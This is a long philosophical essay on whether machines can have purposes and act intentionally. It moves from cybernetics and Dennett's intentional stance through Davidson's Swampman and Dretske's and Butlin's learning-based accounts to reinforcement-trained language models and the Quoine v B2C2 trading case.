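In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked almost every definition in the paper he was responding to. He noted, for example, that under its definition of behavior, a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it are moving, because its relation to its surroundings changes.

His more important objections were about goals. The goal of purposeful behaviour may not exist. Somebody can grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the room, so no signals from the matches guide her hand and she never ends up in any relation to them. Too many things also qualify as purposeful. A clockwork toy that runs into a skirting board and stops there has supplied its own energy and reached a definite position relative to another object, but nobody thinks the skirting board was its goal.

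Requiring feedback excludes the toy, but it does not determine which of a machine's regular effects is its goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it also keeps the metal strip inside it at a certain curvature. Taylor suspected that we can pick out a machine's goal only by tacitly relying on people's purposes. He held that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will bring it about. He did not require the belief to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

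In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener mainly argued that scientists should apply the word "purpose" to machines and people on the same observable grounds. They asked readers to imagine a car chasing a man along a road to run him down, an example quoted in *The Things We Do*. They saw no important difference between a human driver and mechanical sensors and controls when analysing the car's behaviour.

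There may be no difference during the chase. But if the man took off his hat and turned out to be a stranger, a driver who was after his enemy would brake, while a device that follows any warm, upright shape would not. Testing behaviour in more situations can therefore reveal beliefs and desires that one chase does not, so Taylor's view and a behavioural approach are less opposed than they look. Such tests also help with the missing matches, since the person groping in the dark would pick them up if they were there, and a torpedo searching an empty sea would turn towards a ship if one appeared.

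### Because the goal requires it

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor proposed a stricter test. Behaviour has a purpose only if it occurs *because* the goal requires it, so that the fact that the behaviour is needed to reach the goal is enough to bring it about. That fact is about the present situation, so the test does not require a future event to cause the behaviour.

The clockwork toy fails this test because it would have run in the same direction wherever the skirting board had been. The torpedo seems to pass, because it turns whichever way it must to hit the ship. But an engineer can explain each turn without mentioning the ship, by describing how the signal from the sensor moves the rudder. Denis Noble objected in 1967 that something similar holds for any goal-directed system. Whenever a situation requires some behaviour, there should also be a way to describe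 the situation that leaves out the goal and from which the behaviour follows just as reliably.

Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether explanations in terms of purpose are the more basic ones. If physiologists could explain everything people do with laws that never mention goals, he thought, purposive explanation would no longer be fundamental. The torpedo already fails that test, because its engineers know a more basic explanation of what it does. People might fail it too, so Taylor's claim that they have purposes depends on what neuroscience finds.

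### Malcolm's ladder

Norman Malcolm argued in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968) that a complete mechanical explanation would rule out purpose. His main example is a man who, like Mele's Norm, climbs a ladder to fetch his hat. If neurophysiologists could explain every contraction of the man's muscles by earlier states of his nervous system, Malcolm thought, those states would have moved him up the ladder whether or not he wanted his hat, so wanting it would not explain why he climbed.

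Malcolm argued against the obvious reply that the man's wanting the hat depends on those same states of his nervous system. He held that the meaning of "want" makes it true that a person who wants something, thinks a certain action is necessary for it, and meets no obstacle will do that action. Neurophysiological laws, by contrast, are discoveries that could have turned out otherwise. He concluded that explanations by purpose cannot rest on neurophysiological ones the way the gas laws rest on the behaviour of molecules.

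Malcolm concluded that nobody could assert that people are mechanisms without undermining the assertion. Anyone who asserts this is doing something for a reason, but if it were true, nobody would ever do anything for a reason. He admitted that this does not prove the doctrine false.

Alvin Goldman replied the following year in "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose". He suggested that a law of nature might link the man's desire for the hat to a state of his brain, so that he has the desire exactly when he is in that state. Then the desire and the brain state are each sufficient for the climbing. It is also false that he would have climbed without the desire, because he would not have been in that brain state.

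Goldman's reply to the main argument succeeds, and Malcolm's principle about wanting does not change that. Even if it is true by definition that people who want things pursue them, it is not true by definition that *this* man wants his hat. His brain may determine whether he does. As in Davidson's sunburn example, a logical link between two descriptions does not determine what causes what.

If Goldman is right, knowing exactly how a machine works is no reason to deny that it has purposes. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes a similar point, using Daniel Dennett's remark that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little robot. If people made of such parts can choose, being made of mindless parts does not prevent a machine from choosing. But the argument only answers an objection to machines having purposes, and does not show that any machine has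 them. A clock also has a complete mechanical explanation, and Goldman's reply gives no reason to think that it wants to tell the time.

### Predicting a machine from its goals

Dennett distinguishes purposeful machines from others by how we can best predict them. We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but most people who play against one predict them by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the move that best serves that goal. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He says that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is by definition an intentional system, one that has beliefs and desires in the only sense he thinks matters.

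We can predict almost anything from this stance if we choose the desires carefully. For example, we can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there. Dennett answers that we learn nothing from this that we did not already know from treating the lectern as a heavy object. Supposing that the chess computer has desires helps far more, because few opponents could work out its next move from its circuits. Thermostats are in between. "It wants the room to be 20 degrees" is a handy summary of what a thermostat does, but it hardly helps us predict more than a description of the switch would.

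An obvious objection is that the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is predicting. A being who could follow every electron in the chess computer would gain nothing from the stance. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern, which holds whether the computer's opponent pushes a pawn by hand or types the move. List thinks that Dennett's account, taken literally, makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats explanatory success as a good reason to think that a system is an agent, and adds that free will also requires the system's intentional states to make a difference to what it does.

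An interpretation can also fit a system that does nothing. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a formal account of when we can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world and choices based on those beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of choice by someone who cannot see everything relevant.) On this account, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences the hidden world, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation. A theory of action has to exclude such cases, even though a theory of interpretation can accept them.

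### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted to call artificial systems agents without attributing mental states to them. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they first define an agent as any system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accept that this definition does not distinguish a man from an earthquake. They then add three conditions. An agent must interact with its environment, it must be able to change its state without an immediate outside stimulus, and its interactions must be able to change the rules by which it changes state.

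Whether something meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. A program that learns to play noughts and crosses seems to change its rules as it improves, but an observer who can see the learning algorithm sees the program follow one fixed rule throughout. So the same program can be an agent at one level and not at another. Floridi and Sanders find this no more troubling than the fact that a house can be a home to its owner and an asset to her bank.

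In 2023 Floridi applied the idea to language models. He wrote that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything, and called the models "intelligence-free agents". In later work he argues that agency can take different forms in humans, animals, organisations and machines.

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes both words in Floridi's label. A language model produces nothing until a user prompts it, and the user has to know what to ask and whether the answer is any good. So van Lier thinks the model and user form a collaborative agent, an idea she takes from Sven Nyholm's work on automated cars. She thinks this agent has intelligence because one of its members is human. She also objects that if earthquakes are agents, then "agent" means no more than "cause". She would call something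 an agent only if things can be *up to* it.

The objection about earthquakes applies to the broad definition but not to the three conditions, since an earthquake does not revise its own rules. Van Lier's argument from prompting is weaker still. A taxi driver waits for a passenger to name a destination, and the passenger may check the route, but the driver still does the driving. Besides, an AI agent that takes many steps without anyone's approval depends on people much less than a chatbot does.

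Her other question is harder to dismiss. She describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has robots carry them out. Such a laboratory is autonomous compared with an ordinary automated machine. But people have already decided what sort of hypothesis it will consider and what its robots can do, so it could also be described as very thorough automation. The three conditions do not seem to show which description is right.

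### Would it do something else if the world were different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing outputs, if its actions came to have different effects. This test requires neither an interpreter nor a level of abstraction. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does so by accident, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please.

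The simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose three times out of four and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left 30 per cent. If we put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start choosing left. It should also start choosing left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way.

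Two further checks reveal the mouse's goal. In the first, the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting even to where the cheese is, so its earlier adjustments must have been for the sake of their effects. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to work out which events are decisions and what each decision is for. They prove the algorithm correct, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice and can learn about each change the experimenter makes.

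This is the counterfactual part of the teleological account, made precise enough to test. Sehon in effect does the same thing as moving the cheese when he asks whether Amelie would have gone to Boston if Carol had been there. This test also answers Richard Taylor's worry about how to tell a machine's real goal from its other regular effects, provided we can change one without the other.

Suppose somebody replaces the heater in a room with a cooler. A thermostat designed for the heater will switch the cooler on when the room is too cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so on this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained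 by reinforcement learning. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but once a policy is frozen, it usually does not adapt when the world changes.

A driverless car that flashes its left indicator before a left turn could work in several ways. In some countries, lorry drivers flash an indicator to tell the driver behind that it is safe to overtake. Suppose the car moves to a place where everyone reads a left indicator that way. Flashing now makes a collision more likely, because a van behind will speed up and pull alongside just as the car begins to turn. A human driver who learned of the custom would soon find another way to warn the van's driver, perhaps by braking gently well before the junction.

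If the car has a rule that turns the indicator on thirty metres before every left turn, it will carry on flashing. Like the thermostat, it is not an agent by itself. Only the car together with its engineers counts as one, because they would rewrite the rule. But a different car might predict how nearby drivers will respond to each of its possible actions, correct its predictions when they turn out wrong, and choose the action least likely to lead to a collision. After a few near misses, this car would stop flashing and start braking early. On Kenton and colleagues' definition it is an agent by itself, even though it flashed at the same points as the first car on its first day in the new town.

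The second car's flashing may have more than one purpose. If other drivers began to ignore indicators completely, flashing would no longer serve any purpose for a car that flashed only to influence them. If the second car kept flashing, perhaps its makers had also given it the aim of complying with the traffic code, and we could check this by changing the code.

The verdict on frozen policies applies less clearly to language models. Their parameters stay fixed while they answer, but the text they receive can describe a change in how things work. If someone tells an AI agent that the command for deleting files now only archives them, it may well choose another command. To that extent it adapts without retraining, as a person does when she reads a notice. Whether it passes the test will vary from one change to another, and the same agent may keep using the old command if nobody tells it about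 the change.

If a system adapts well to many changes, we can learn a great deal about its surroundings from how it adapts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses the example of a doctor whose patients may have either of two diseases that we cannot observe. If one disease disappears, the doctor changes her treatments to suit the new population. We can work out how common the diseases are, and whether one causes the other, by watching how she adapts to enough changes of this kind. In simulations, this method was highly accurate even when the decision-maker was allowed fairly serious mistakes.

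The result brings systems that pass the test widely closer to the belief and desire that Richard Taylor required. But it concerns what an observer could recover from a whole range of a system's responses. It does not yet show that the system itself uses a model of the world when it responds, or that it must have beliefs about what causes what.

### A goal of its own

None of these tests depends on where a goal comes from, which *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) treats as the most important question. The paper belongs to a tradition that explains the mind by starting from living bodies, and it sets three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must be an individual that its own activity produces and maintains. It must generate its own norms or goals. And it must be the source of its interaction with its environment and keep that interaction going.

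A bacterium needs sugar to stay alive, so swimming away from it is a failure for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks. When a thermostat fails, the people in the room suffer, but the thermostat lasts just as well at 10 degrees as at 20.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model does not produce itself, and nothing it writes affects it. After training, even a long conversation leaves no trace in it, so developers have to store the record outside the model and feed it back in. They compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", which takes part in tasks that have a purpose but does not have that purpose itself. They acknowledge that if the mind is information processing, it is difficult to deny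 that such systems are agents.

The condition about norms explains, as the other accounts do not, why it seems odd to say that a torpedo has failed, rather than its makers or crew. As a condition on action, however, it seems too strict. A taxi driver takes his destination from the passenger, and a soldier may take nearly all his goals from other people, but both act. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that each adopts the goal as part of a life he is keeping going. Hunger strikers are harder to accommodate, because they act intentionally on a norm that they fully accept, even though following it is killing them. To say that this norm comes from their self-maintenance, we have to count a person's commitments as part of the self she maintains, and then it is less clear why that self has to be alive.

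Self-maintenance may also not be enough for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, deny that single-celled organisms are agents, because their reactions to light, for example, seem to depend on the kind of organism they are and not on their individual histories. For them, an agent's actions and goals must always reflect what that individual has experienced and learned. They count a cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables as an agent, but not a Mars rover. They think the language models of 2024 were not agents either, although adding lasting memories and goals might change this. If they are right about cells, a machine that repaired and recharged itself would not be an agent just by doing so.

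### Goals without intentions

We can explain the behavior of the driverless car that gives up flashing by what that behavior achieves, and we can say what the car would do if flashing had a different effect. The same is true of a human driver, but not of a clock or a rock. The car's makers gave it the aim of avoiding collisions, but that aim now controls what the car does even in circumstances they never foresaw.

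This still falls short of intentional action in several ways. Intentional action depends on how the agent thinks of what she is doing. A child may intend to draw a triangle with three equal sides without knowing that its angles will also be equal. She draws the equal sides intentionally, but not the equal angles. We cannot test a drawing machine for this difference by separating equal sides from equal angles, because no triangle has one without the other. Such tests can show which of two outcomes a system pursues when the outcomes can occur separately, but the child intends only one of two outcomes that always occur together.

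They are also tests of systems, whereas an action is a particular event. Suppose a short circuit turns on the second car's indicator just before a left turn, a moment before the car would have turned it on anyway. The car is as goal-directed as before, but this flash had no purpose. It is like the driver's cramp, and to exclude it we have to ask what caused this particular flash.

A more basic problem is that parts of people can pass the test without anyone acting. When you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the opposite way to keep your view steady. In the 1970s, Gonshor and Melvill Jones had volunteers wear goggles that swapped left and right for up to four weeks, so the normal reflex made their view less steady than it would have been without it. Over time the reflex weakened and then partly reversed. It adapted because the eye movements now had a different effect, so it meets Kenton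 and colleagues' definition. But the volunteers did not move their eyes that way intentionally. If asked why she was doing it, a volunteer could have answered that she wasn't aware that she was, which is the first of Anscombe's ways of refusing the question.

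## Does it matter how a machine came to behave as it does?

Suppose two driverless cars both brake early before a left turn, which gives the van behind time to slow down. An engineer wrote a rule that makes the first car do this. The second car learned to do it by trial and error, because it had fewer near misses when it braked early. One morning, a junction ahead and a van close behind set off the braking in both cars. The cars differ only in their histories, and some philosophers think that a machine needs a history of learning to have reasons of its own. Davidson also thought that history matters, even though his theory of action seems to be entirely about immediate causes.

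### Silicon friends and absent dogs

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) contains two papers from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", about what an artefact would need to think and act. He saw no obstacle in principle to making such an artefact, because a person is a physical object that obeys physical laws, and people could in theory build an object just like a person. Its origin would not matter. If Davidson had learned that his best friend hatched from an egg, he would probably still have believed that the friend could think. Its materials would not matter either, and he said that he would not be greatly surprised to find that Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips.

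An artefact would need to know a great deal, however. A computer can display the fact that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but Davidson denied that it knows this if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. To have one belief or desire, it would need very many others. For the same reason, he thought the chess computers of his day played chess only in a metaphorical sense.

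A programmer could in principle supply all this information, but Davidson also required a history of causal dealings with the world. He argued for this by criticising Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a questioner who sees only typed answers cannot tell it from a person. Davidson agreed that if a machine's answers are in perfect English and show a good knowledge of the world, thought must be responsible for them, but the thought need not be the machine's. A programmer who understands English may have given the machine rules that connect words only with other words. The machine then means nothing by its answers, even though they have a meaning that the programmer supplied.

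Letting the questioner watch the machine deal with its surroundings would help, but Davidson thought even this might not be enough. A machine with a camera might output "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in front of it. We would normally assume that a person who does this has come across dogs before, but somebody may have installed the machine's ability ready-made. Borrowing an argument from Hilary Putnam, Davidson imagined a man who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this man first meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to say the same things as other English speakers, and only his past gives his word a different meaning. Davidson concluded that a computer that has never dealt with dogs cannot mean dog by "dog".

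A machine that learned from its own dealings with the world could meet this requirement. We would take longer to understand it than to understand a person, because we can usually guess a good deal about a person's past by looking at her.

### Swampman at the junction

In 1987, Davidson applied the requirement to an extreme imaginary case. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, entirely by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts because he has not yet interacted with anything, not because of his odd origin. He cannot remember Davidson's friends because he has never met them before.

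Suppose the lightning had instead duplicated our driver. The duplicate drives up to a junction and his arm goes up, with the same nerve impulses and muscle contractions as the original driver's. For Davidson, acting requires a belief and a pro attitude. The duplicate has neither, because he lacks the required past, so the movement of his arm is a mere event. Davidson's theory of action therefore depends on formative history after all, since it requires a reason to cause the movement, and whether a state is a reason depends on the agent's past.

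Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts the claim about reference but not the conclusion about thought. His version of Swampman is Robo-John, who behaves exactly like a man called John but came together in a sandstorm. Robo-John cannot mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing connects him with Plato, but this only deprives him of some concepts. A person who dreams about unicorns is thinking, although unicorns do not exist. Kuczynski argues that a brain in a vat could understand what a leg is by knowing what legs do, without any causal connection to a leg. It would also be absurd to say that you are a better mathematician than a duplicate of your brain because you have interacted with the outside world and it has not.

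The mathematical example is the biggest problem for Davidson. The dreamer is a smaller one, because she has probably seen horses and horns. Understanding legs by what they do also requires some grasp of walking and standing, and Davidson could ask where that grasp came from. Kuczynski thinks a brain in a vat obviously has a mental life. It is much less obvious that a computer does, and he leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

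If Kuczynski is right, the driver's duplicate could have a reason to raise his arm. He might think "there is a vehicle behind me, and it ought to slow down", a thought that does not refer to anything he has met before. He could then raise his arm intentionally. Melden would probably still deny that the duplicate was signalling, because he has never learned the rules of the road.

### Triggering and structuring causes

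In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to explain how the meaning of an inner state could affect what a body does. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Perhaps beliefs are similar, and a brain state moves an arm because of its electrical and chemical properties, not because of what the state is about.

Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. The triggering cause of a movement sets it off on a particular occasion. The structuring cause arranged the system so that this sort of trigger produces this sort of movement. When a room cools, the metal strip in a thermostat bends, closes a switch and turns on the heater. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the heater is the structuring cause. Triggering causes belong to the immediate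 causal history and structuring causes to the formative history.

The bending of the thermostat's strip indicates that the room is cold. The electrician knew this and wanted a warm room, and therefore connected the strip to the heater. So what the strip indicates helps explain why the heater comes on, but only because it was part of the electrician's reason for connecting them, not because the thermostat had a reason of its own.

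Learning can produce the same sort of arrangement without an electrician. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when there is a red pellet in view. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On this view, an output is an action if it comes about through an arrangement that meets three conditions:

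1. A type of internal state goes along with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce this type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state goes along with that feature.

The bird would not have learned to peck if its visual state had been correlated with gravel instead of red pellets. The fact that the state indicates red pellets therefore helps explain why the bird pecks, and the explanation doesn't involve anyone else's purposes. Dretske was willing to say that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it. In this sense, learning, unlike design, gives a system reasons of its own.

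Dennett asked why evolution could not do this as well as learning. Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state must register the season and bring about the change, and natural selection favoured plants that had such a state. Dretske thought that selection explains why there are plants of this kind, but not why this particular plant changes colour. Unlike the bird, which pecks because of what happened to it, the plant changes colour because of its genes, and would do so even if the change had never done it any good.

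This is a plausible way to separate the bird from the plant, but learning is not enough for intentional action. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal because it went along with food, and nobody thinks they salivated on purpose. The same goes for the eye reflex that adapted to reversing goggles.

Jerry Fodor raised another difficulty for Dretske's account, which needs a period in which a state acquires its meaning, followed by a period in which it can be wrong. Fodor asked whether a whistle blows to mark the end of the first period. Birds have no such marker, but many machines have something like one, because developers stop adjusting a network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, before they release it.

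### Why Butlin thinks only some learners have goals

Butlin accepts Dretske's emphasis on learning but thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His main example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. In training, AlexNet received a picture and assigned a probability to each category. An algorithm then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights to make that label more likely. This is supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies what the output should have been.

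AlexNet seems to meet all three conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern with the output "panda" because of that correlation. Yet it is hard to see what goal AlexNet is pursuing. It performs a function, but a heart also performs a function without pursuing a goal.

Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Nobody told DQN which move was correct. It received only the picture on the screen and any change in the score, and each move affected which picture came next. A move that earns nothing may still be necessary for scoring later, so DQN had to learn the long-run value of moves. It kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that would follow from making move a in situation s. After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of this error:

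R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best move available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that picking up a key in a game earns nothing, but using it to open a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let each adjustment remove half the error. The first time the system picks up the key and opens the chest, the error is 0 for the key and 10 for the chest, so the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The system has begun to favour picking up the key because doing so lets it open the chest, although picking up the key never earned a point.

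For Butlin, a system is an agent with goals if it has learned to produce outputs because of their instrumental value, meaning that they contribute to later success by affecting its next inputs. It could do this by learning a model of its surroundings and looking ahead, or just by averaging the total reward that followed each move over many previous attempts. But a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify if pulling a lever never changes the situation it faces next.

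Butlin also considers a mimic, a second network trained by supervised learning to make the same move DQN would make in every situation. He says the mimic is not an agent because its own training was not sensitive to the instrumental value of the moves, even though that value explains why they are in the training data. He thinks DQN itself remains an agent if its developers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, frozen systems usually do not count as agents.

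People also learn by imitation, which makes the verdict on the mimic less obvious. A child may learn to tie her shoelaces by copying her father, and she ties them intentionally even if she has never tried any other method. Butlin can reply that she also understands that untied shoes fall off, and that reasoning about consequences counts, just as learning by trial and error does. A network that only copies DQN may do no such reasoning. But this reply makes the network's status depend partly on what happens in it now, not just on how it learned.

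### Language models after reinforcement learning

Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only by prediction are not agents. In such training, the model's predictions do not affect the next input, so the model cannot learn to produce a word for its effects on later inputs. A finished model does receive its own words back as input, but its training did not prepare it to use this.

Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described how it had trained its model R1-Zero. It started with a model trained to predict text, gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded it for answering correctly and following a required format. DeepSeek did not first show the model worked examples of reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote longer passages of reasoning before it answered and began to go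 back over earlier steps.

R1-Zero seems to meet Butlin's condition. Each token it outputs becomes part of its next input, and a line of reasoning may receive no reward itself but make a correct answer more likely. The training method credited every token in an answer according to how that answer scored against others to the same problem. This is crude, but Butlin accepts averaging the rewards that followed each move, which is also crude.

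It seems better to treat each token as an output, because the model cannot take back a token once it has produced it, and every later token depends on it. Someone could object that the real output is the whole answer, so the model produces one output, gets one reward and moves on to an unrelated problem, much like the program with the slot machines. This objection hardly applies when developers train a model on long tasks with tools, since the model can then learn to run tests on its code because seeing the results leads to working code.

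DeepSeek also produced real examples of Butlin's mimics. It trained several smaller models to imitate text generated with R1, a successor to R1-Zero, without any reinforcement learning of their own. On Butlin's account, R1 acquired goals but these models did not, at least not from that training, even when they solve a problem with the same steps as R1.

Few models have such a simple history, since most of their knowledge and many of their habits come from prediction. Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as the right sort of learning comes to explain more of what they do. The same model may therefore run a test because running tests led to rewards, and choose a phrase only because many writers have used it. Butlin also says having a goal in his sense is not the same as having a goal in mind. His account might show that a model's output has a purpose that comes from the model's own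 training, but not that the model intended the output.

### Whose meaning is it?

John Searle thought that no amount of training would make this kind of difference. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his view, a computer's symbols, like the words in a book, have only derived meaning, which comes from the people who use and interpret them. He thought human thoughts have a meaning of their own, which he attributed to the causal powers of brains.

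If Searle is right, reinforcement learning merely replaces one rulebook with another. Swampman has a brain with the same powers as Davidson's, so on Searle's view he should be able to think as soon as lightning creates him. Searle and Davidson therefore disagree about both Swampman and whether a machine could acquire thoughts by learning.

Dennett thought human meaning is derived too. He started from a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but a state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", because the new owners chose the machine for that job. An American quarter now counts as a fake. If the machine had arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett thought, no further fact would settle what its state meant when the first coin went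 in.

Most people accept this about drinks machines but not about themselves, so Dennett imagined someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to protect her capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots without her help. It makes its own plans, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon her. Dennett argued that if all the robot's goals are merely derived because she built it for her own purposes, then ours are too, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes.

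The comparison is inexact because the robot's owner had a purpose and natural selection has none, so Searle could deny that natural selection gives us derived meaning at all. Still, Dennett's example makes it hard to believe that being made for a purpose prevents a thing from having goals of its own. If parents have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, the child's later wish to be a dentist is still the child's own.

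Language models also complicate Davidson's story about the programmer. A model's use of the word "dog" is connected to dogs through enormous numbers of writers, many of whom had met dogs, rather than through a programmer. Davidson allowed that thoughts can be connected to their objects indirectly, as ours about Plato must be, but he thought the most basic cases require direct causal contact. A model trained only on text has had no such contact with dogs, though it may have had it with computer files. If it has spent its training opening, changing and deleting files and receiving the results, it has a better claim to mean file by "file" than dog by "dog".

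### The same weights by chance

A language model's weights are a long list of numbers, so we can imagine a Swampman that is easier to examine. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict text and then trains it by reinforcement learning on tasks with files. Elsewhere, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights, which is absurdly unlikely but possible. Someone runs both models on identical computers and asks each to delete any duplicate photographs in a folder. Each outputs a command to compare the files, reads the result and outputs a command to delete the copies.

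The two deletions have the same immediate causal history, computation for computation. The models would also respond the same way if the files were different or the delete command stopped working, so teleological tests that rely on such counterfactuals cannot distinguish them. For Dennett, the intentional stance works equally well on both models, and neither has a deeper purpose that the other lacks. Searle would deny that either model means anything. On Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, however, only the trained model can have a reason or a goal. Butlin likewise accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

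A defender of the history requirement has to explain how copies of a trained model can have goals. Developers copy weights to thousands of computers, and most of those copies have never undergone any training, but it would be silly to say that only the original file has goals. The natural answer is that a copy inherits the original's history, because its weights result from that training. The random list doesn't inherit this history, since the trained model played no part in producing it.

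This answer is consistent, and it identifies a real difference. The trained model may compare files before deleting them partly because it lost rewards for deleting the wrong ones, whereas the chance model just happens to have the same disposition. But this difference concerns why each model has the disposition, not what it was doing when it deleted these photographs. If the trained model deleted them to tidy the folder, it is hard to believe that the chance model did not, since every step that led to the deletion was the same.

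The history requirement is more convincing about what words refer to. If a user called Anna had taken part in the trained model's training, only that model could at first use "Anna" to refer to her, however similar the two models' outputs looked. The chance model could begin to refer to her once she had typed something into it. Similarly, Davidson could allow Swampman to acquire thoughts as he deals with the world, but Davidson admitted that it is unclear what sort of history different kinds of thought require.

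### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Courts sometimes have to decide whose state of mind counts when software does something that nobody intended. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. On 19 April 2017 the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades, or roughly 10 bitcoin per ether. At the market price of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, B2C2 would have received about 12 bitcoin.

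The trouble had begun six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Quoine had been responsible for about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades (standing offers to buy and sell), and the list of available offers gradually shrank. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

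By then the best price available was B2C2's. Its director Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of its program, had foreseen that the list of offers might be empty. The program needed a starting price, so he had set it to use 10 bitcoin if it could not find enough genuine offers. In Dretske's terms, the shortage of offers was the triggering cause of the strange price, and Boonen's programming was the structuring cause. Boonen had the reason for the price, just as the electrician had the reason for the thermostat's wiring.

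Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other defences, that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until after they had happened.

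The Singapore Court of Appeal held that, for deterministic programs, it had to look at the programmer's state of mind. The main question was whether the programmer, Boonen, had known or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had set out to take advantage of this. The judges would also take into account whether the person running a program later discovered that others were making a mistake and left it running to profit.

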